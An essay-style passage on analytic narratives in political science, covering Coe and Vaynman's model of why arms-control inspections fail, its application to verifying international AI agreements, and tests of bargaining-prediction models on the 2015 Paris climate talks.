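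Telling the story in stages shows clearly what each argument fails to explain. But it also lets the researcher add a new player whenever the facts don't fit, so the researcher needs to check the finished explanation against facts not used to build it. For example, if the United States joined because it feared communism, its support should have weakened as that fear receded. The quotas did collapse in 1989, as the Cold War was ending, but that timing is consistent with too many other explanations to settle the matter.

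Robles-Baez, Medina and Bucheli (2025) studied talks between Brazil and Colombia in the 1930s and found that early attempts at a coffee cartel failed because of differences within each country over land ownership and the type of coffee grown. A model that treated each country as a single player would have left out these differences.

### Fitting a model after the fact

Bates already knew that the United States had joined when he began writing his explanation of why. Elster (2000), in *Rational Choice History*, called the book "a case of excessive ambition". According to Mongin's summary of the dispute, Elster objected that researchers cannot observe motives and have to infer them from behaviour, which is especially risky in history because the records have so many gaps. A researcher who infers motives this way can nearly always find some that fit the behaviour.

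The five authors replied that there was no better alternative to rational choice theory, and that applying it to history made its problems no worse. This defence is weak because it leaves the original problem in place. They conceded more to three other critics in *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000), agreeing that they had an approach rather than a method, and that no chapter went far in showing how to apply its model elsewhere. They also proposed dropping a model if the story has to appeal too often to forces outside the model, but did not specify how often is too often.

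They also advised against borrowing standard models, such as the prisoner's dilemma, without adapting them to the case, because the same model can end in success or failure depending on the context. Yet Mongin observes that Bates himself borrowed his arguments this way.

A stronger safeguard is to require that the assumptions also explain facts other than the one that prompted them. Greif's comparison with other cities applies this test, as does Levi's chapter on military conscription, which compares France with the United States and uses Prussia as a check. Mongin considers these tests loose but worthwhile.

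Mongin's own analytic narrative examines Napoleon's decision, the day before the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, to send a large part of his army after the Prussians. Napoleon then lost to a combined British, Dutch and Prussian force. In the model, splitting the army was his best choice if the purpose was to keep the Prussians away from the battle and certain quantities lay within suitable limits. But Napoleon's orders do not survive in full, so his purpose is a conjecture. The model shows that a sensible commander could have made this decision, but not that Napoleon made it for this reason.

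Levi and Weingast think such a study can identify the features of other situations to which the same logic applies, but they do not expect its findings to generalise. The coffee case therefore suggests asking whether somebody outside the race, such as a chip supplier, could refuse to deal with those who break an AI agreement, but it cannot predict whether the agreement would last.

### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

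In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) started with a general model and then tested it on several cases, somewhat as Fearon did with deterrence. They wanted to know why states keep arming when it is so expensive. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of this by agreeing to the settlement that an arms race would otherwise produce. The usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. It doesn't explain why states so often refuse to do so.

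In the model, one state might arm, and its rival might respond by attacking or by arming too. They can instead make a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and its rival offers it better terms in their other disputes. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors. If it doesn't, its rival relies on spies and satellites. Inspectors are more likely to catch cheating, but they may learn things that would help the rival in a war, such as where the first state's defences are weak.

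For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Suppose that a state gains 6 by arming secretly if nobody notices and loses 4 if its rival finds out. It will comply with a deal not to arm if the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting state, which will attack if an attack is worth more than 5.

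| Chance of detecting cheating | Does the inspected state comply? | Value of an attack if inspectors learn few secrets | Value of an attack if they learn many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (spies alone) | No | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | No | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | Yes | 6 | 10 |

If inspectors learn few secrets, a deal works when they catch between 60% and 80% of cheating. Perfect inspections would make the deal fail because the inspecting state would then prefer to attack. If inspectors learn many secrets, no level of inspection works, because any level high enough to deter cheating would also make the inspecting state prefer to attack. If spies alone could catch 60% of cheating, the two states would not need inspectors.

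Coe and Vaynman's own model is more elaborate, with payoffs that continue indefinitely, and they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm. Surprisingly, if inspectors learn nothing except whether the state is cheating, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect inspections, a state that cheats merely starts the arms race that would have happened anyway, and its rival sees this at once, so neither side is worse off for having tried the deal.

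### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and almost all the obstructed visits were to places such as this office's sites or his palaces. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

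On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. This is nearly conclusive evidence of his motive. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this dilemma. That is less certain, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have continued even if it had been sure he had no weapons.

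Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers quickly, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were, which the head of the Admiralty, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, called "the bareness of the cupboard".

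The British case fits the model less well than they suggest. British ministers worried less about an attack by the inspecting state than about France discovering that their promise to defend it against Germany was worthless. The American fear that Japanese inspectors would learn about the defences of the Philippines fits better.

The Cold War cases can be compared over time. Talks to freeze the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement. By then, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos without anyone's permission. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably track. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The eventual treaty, which banned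 land-based intermediate-range missiles, allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

This sequence is good evidence that better technology and narrower inspections can rescue an agreement. But Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections during the second round of talks, when they concluded that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. Leaders who want an agreement for other reasons may judge inspections safe partly because they want a deal. Researchers still risk fitting the explanation after the fact unless they measure how dangerous inspections are independently of whether the parties accepted them.

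Historians also offer other explanations. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might otherwise have led to war between them. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) accepts that inspection creates a risk of espionage, but thinks analysts should first ask whether the adversaries are willing to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that their cases matter, but not that the inspection problem caused all of that spending.

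### Inspecting AI without giving it away

The problem is worse when inspections have to be more intrusive and when inspectors would see more than they need to check. AI will probably be a hard case on both counts. Inspectors would have to find out how chips are used as well as count them, and the buildings they visit may also contain model weights, algorithms and users' data. Baker and colleagues cite Coe and Vaynman on the danger of leaks and argue that any system for checking AI agreements has to protect confidential information.

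A leak of weights could be worse than most leaks from a missile base, because the inspected country might lose its lead by proving that it had kept its promise.

The sensor at the missile factory is the most helpful precedent. A similar device in a data centre would confirm that a training run stayed within the agreed limit without revealing what the model had learned. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party inspector that both sides trust and neither can infiltrate. The outside evaluators now working inside some AI companies have a similar role, although a government would probably demand stronger guarantees than a company does.

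Even perfect devices might not be enough, because one assumption of Coe and Vaynman's model fits missiles better than AI. In their model, arming only wastes resources, so two rivals always have something to gain by avoiding it. AI development also produces valuable products, so both rivals may gain by racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and in that case inspections would not stop them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* avoids this difficulty by assuming that leaders strongly want an agreement. That assumption is reasonable for a study of inspection methods, but it leaves open whether anyone will use them.

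### Predicting a bargain from experts' estimates

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's method combines models with expert judgement to predict the outcome of negotiations that are still under way. Experts place each party's position on a scale, usually from 0 to 100, and estimate how much influence the party has and how much it cares about the issue. A bargaining model then predicts the outcome, so the experts do not have to forecast it themselves.

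The simplest way to use such estimates is to multiply each party's influence by its concern to get its weight. Suppose three countries are negotiating a limit on AI training, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete ban).

| Country | Position | Influence | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted mean is (6 × 20 + 3 × 50 + 1 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37. The weighted median is the position at which the running total of the weights, starting from the lowest position, reaches half the total. Country A alone has more than half the weight, so the median is its position, 20.

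The median and the mean reflect different assumptions about how negotiations work. If the side with more weight wins, A can defeat any proposal other than the median of 20. If everybody loses when the talks fail, A may accept something stricter to keep the others in the talks, and the mean is a better guess. The median can also be very sensitive to errors. If the experts overestimated A's weight by 2 and underestimated B's by 2, the correct median is 50 instead of 20, while the mean rises only from 37 to 43.

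*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and three colleagues, compares how well models of this kind predict European Union decisions. Simple averages of the parties' positions did about as well as much more elaborate models. Christopher Achen, one of the editors, offered a theoretical explanation, arguing that the weighted mean approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how parties will share the gains from an agreement.

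Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, adds threats. It represents the negotiation as a series of two-party encounters. One party can ask the other to change its position, and the other can accept or make a counter-proposal. Either may then offer a compromise or apply pressure, and a party under pressure can retaliate or give in. The parties are unsure how tough the others are and learn from each encounter. The simulation ends when the average party expects to do worse by continuing, or when a party with a veto prefers to stop.

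### The 90% claim and the Paris climate talks

Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Paris*, write that their model and its predecessors have accurately predicted outcomes more than 90% of the time, based on hundreds of published applications and many more confidential ones. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate, how difficult the questions were, and whether the figure includes every forecast. Outsiders cannot check the confidential applications.

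The rest of the article reports a much better test, which Bueno de Mesquita ran with rival researchers. They identified 13 issues in the 2015 Paris climate negotiations, such as how much money countries would promise and whether their targets would be binding. For each issue, they placed the possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated the positions of 16 countries and groups of countries from 185 documents and interviews with negotiators, and published their forecasts before the final round of talks.

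The researchers compared the Predictioneer's Game with the Exchange Model, in which parties concede on issues they care less about in return for gains on issues they care more about. One version of the Exchange Model allowed trades across all 13 issues, and the other only within groups of related issues. They also asked 38 experts to predict the outcomes.

| Forecast | Average error, in points | Issues within 10 points | Issues within 20 points | Issues within 30 points |
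|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Exchange Model, related issues only | 18.6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Exchange Model, all issues | 24.4 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 50 on every issue | 18.8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The accuracy of the Predictioneer's Game was therefore 31%, 62% or 85%, depending on whether a forecast had to be within 10, 20 or 30 points. The last row follows from Sprinz and colleagues' figures, though they did not test it as a method. Someone who knew nothing about climate policy and guessed the middle of every scale would have done about as well as the model. A high success rate may therefore be less impressive than it sounds. This does not prove that the model is useless, since the researchers' choice of scales determined where the middle was.

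Averaging the experts' answers made them much more accurate. A typical expert was off by 20.8 points, and the average was off by less than that on all 13 issues. The average was also closer than the Predictioneer's Game on nine issues, but with so few issues this could be due to chance.

To establish the right answers, the researchers asked 12 outside experts to score the finished agreement. The six who replied differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues, so the researchers scored it themselves. When specialists disagree this much about what a treaty requires, small differences in accuracy between methods mean little. The model was also at a disadvantage because the study treated each country or group as one party, while the model's users normally want estimates for the factions within each country.

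Such models have had successes. Bueno de Mesquita and Frans Stokman, who used the Exchange Model, both predicted that the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen would fail. Stokman also correctly identified the two issues that would block a comprehensive agreement, one of which was whether developing countries would have to make emissions cuts that others could verify. For someone preparing talks on AI, a warning about which issues could block agreement would be more useful than a precise score.

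A model can also estimate what would happen if one party changed its position, which an average of experts' forecasts cannot do. The Paris study did not test this ability. The talks were held largely in private, so the researchers could not observe whether the parties changed their positions as the models predicted.
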